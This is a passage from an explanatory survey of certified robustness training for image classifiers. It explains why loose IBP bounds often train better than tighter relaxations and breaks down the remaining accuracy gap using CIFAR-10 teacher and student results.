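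Certified training can tighten bounds by shrinking terms that cancel, such as the pair K·R(x₁ + c) − K·R(x₁ + c). The pair never changes the output, so ordinary training does not change K. Suppose the pair accounts for the whole gap between the IBP bound of −2 and the true minimum of 1. As certified training shrinks K to zero, the bound rises to 1 and the loss falls from 2.13 to 0.31.

The same thing happens to other weights whose effects cancel, so the certified loss favors weights whose products along different paths have the same sign. Baader and colleagues describe the effect as heavy regularization that makes networks certifiable but severely reduces their standard accuracy. Melis and colleagues cite the finding by Mao, Müller and colleagues that training improves tightness only when it uses IBP.

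Narrower intervals also leave fewer neurons unstable. A ReLU whose input interval has midpoint 0.5 is unstable if the radius is 2, because the interval contains 0, but stable if the radius is 0.3. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) notes that certified training can reduce the number of unstable ReLUs in this way, which makes branch and bound easier. In one of its tests, on a network trained with CROWN-IBP for radius 2/255, a complete verifier certified 39.5% of 200 images. The same share resisted attack, so no image remained undecided.

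Verifying the newest networks still takes a lot of computing time. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck for certified training, because better training is of limited use if the guarantees can't be established in a reasonable time. However, Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit per image on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100 did not change their comparison of methods. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it reduced the total time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend designing training methods that make networks faster to verify, rather than raising time limits further to certify a few more images.

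### Why the loosest bounds often train best

A tighter relaxation is closer to the true worst case, but training with one does not always produce a network that certifies more images. At 8/255 in 2018, IBP certified 32.04% of images and the tighter method by Wong and colleagues certified 21.78%. At 2/255 the tighter method was ahead, with 53.89% to 50.02%. Part of the difference at 8/255 may come from speed, since Gowal and colleagues could train a network with 230,000 hidden neurons using IBP but could not scale the tighter method to that size.

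Speed doesn't fully explain IBP's advantage, because IBP often does better on networks of equal size too. Jovanović and colleagues traced this to two properties of the training loss, which Baader and colleagues summarize as continuity and sensitivity. Only IBP was favorable in both respects among the relaxations Jovanović and colleagues studied.

The lower bound from linear bound propagation can change discontinuously during training, even for a single neuron. Take R(x + θ) on the box [−1, 1], where θ is a trainable bias. The neuron's input ranges from θ − 1 to θ + 1. Linear bound propagation chooses the lower line that minimizes the area between its upper and lower lines, so the slope is 0 when θ is just below 0 and 1 when θ is just above. The lower bound on the output therefore jumps from 0 to about −1 as θ increases past 0, although the true minimum is 0 on both sides. IBP gives the correct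 lower bound of 0 in both cases.

Such jumps are a problem because training follows the gradient, which describes how the loss changes under very small changes to the weights. The gradient does not reflect a nearby jump, so a small step that should lower the loss can instead raise it sharply.

Sensitivity describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights where there is no jump. Linear bound propagation divides by u − l at every unstable neuron, and the results determine the lines for later layers. Its bounds therefore depend on the weights in a more complicated way than IBP's do, and the gradient at one point can be a poor approximation of the gradient a short distance away.

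If this account is correct, a smoother loss should allow tighter relaxations to train well. Balauca and colleagues tested this in 2025, in a paper that *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* cites as an attempt to overcome these optimization problems. They used Gaussian smoothing, which replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. For the neuron above, random changes to θ with a standard deviation of 0.1 turn the jump at 0 into a slope. The average lower bound is close to 0 at θ = −0.3, about −0.46 at θ = 0 and close to −0.7 at θ = 0.3. Gaussian smoothing made tight relaxations usable for certified training.

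That supports the optimization explanation over the idea that loose bounds are better in themselves. However, all the leading methods for ReLU networks still use IBP.

The retuning by Kaulen and colleagues also suggests that the paradox depends on the radius. CROWN-IBP computes the intervals inside the network with IBP and can use tighter linear bounds for the output. At a radius of 2/255, it certified 60.94% of images, about 5 points more than plain IBP, and the search favored keeping a larger share of the linear bounds until the end of training. At 8/255, good results required a share close to zero, and plain IBP certified slightly more images than CROWN-IBP.

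### Why an accuracy gap remains

Even the best certified networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. Four common explanations are that robustness itself reduces accuracy, that the relaxations are too limited, that the networks are too small, and that training fails to find good weights. The CC-Dist networks help distinguish between these explanations because the teacher and student have the same architecture.

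| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, unchanged images | 88.23% | 78.16% |
| Teacher, under attack | 73.26% | 41.62% |
| Student, unchanged images | 81.55% | 55.13% |
| Student, under attack | 70.71% | 36.80% |
| Student, certified | 64.60% | 35.52% |

Much of the gap is unrelated to certification. Nobody trained the teachers to have tight bounds, yet at 8/255 attacks defeat the teacher on more than half of all test images. Even a perfect verifier could certify this network on at most 41.62% of them. Training against the larger radius also lowers the teacher's standard accuracy by 10 points. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images are large enough for a classifier to be both robust and correct on every training image, so this drop doesn't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy. The drop arises with existing training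 methods and appears on new images.

Loose bounds after training account for less. For the student, the attack fails but the verifier can't find a proof either on 6.1% of test images at 2/255 and 1.3% at 8/255. A perfect verifier could certify at most these additional images.

The relaxation may do more damage during training, by ruling out weights that would have made the network accurate. At 8/255, the student's standard accuracy is 23 points below the teacher's. The existence theorems of 2019 to 2025 show that a network can be both accurate and certifiable with IBP, but they don't guarantee one at the sizes people train, so they leave this explanation open. Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations would give training more suitable networks to choose from, if someone solved the optimization problems. Like Mao and colleagues, they also proved limits on exact bounds, but a robustness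 certificate needs only a positive margin, so those limits don't directly explain the gap.

Network size is harder to assess. The teachers reach 88% standard accuracy with this architecture, but tight bounds may take many more neurons than accuracy alone. Kaulen and colleagues tried narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions at 2/255. The wide version did very well overall, although the standard one produced more than half of the best tradeoffs for SABR. They caution that their limit of 300 seconds per image may have favored smaller networks, which are quicker to verify.

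The evidence for optimization is more direct. If new training settings improve a network while its architecture and verifier stay the same, those two did not cause the earlier shortfall. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, retuning raised standard accuracy from the 67.60% of an earlier benchmark to 76.33%, and certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%. On TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, it raised SABR's standard accuracy from 30.58% to 42.10% and its certified accuracy from 20.96% to 27.42%. Distillation, which added a teacher to an existing loss, also raised average certified accuracy at 2/255, from 63.51% to 64.43%.

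Better tuning has helped much less at large radii. At 8/255, the four retuned methods all certify between 34% and 36% of CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, they all certify between 93% and 94%, and Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit there. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet's 40.39% is consistent with this and shows that it is possible to certify more than 36% of the images. But SortNet is 8 points behind the best ReLU network at 2/255, so any such limitation depends on the radius.
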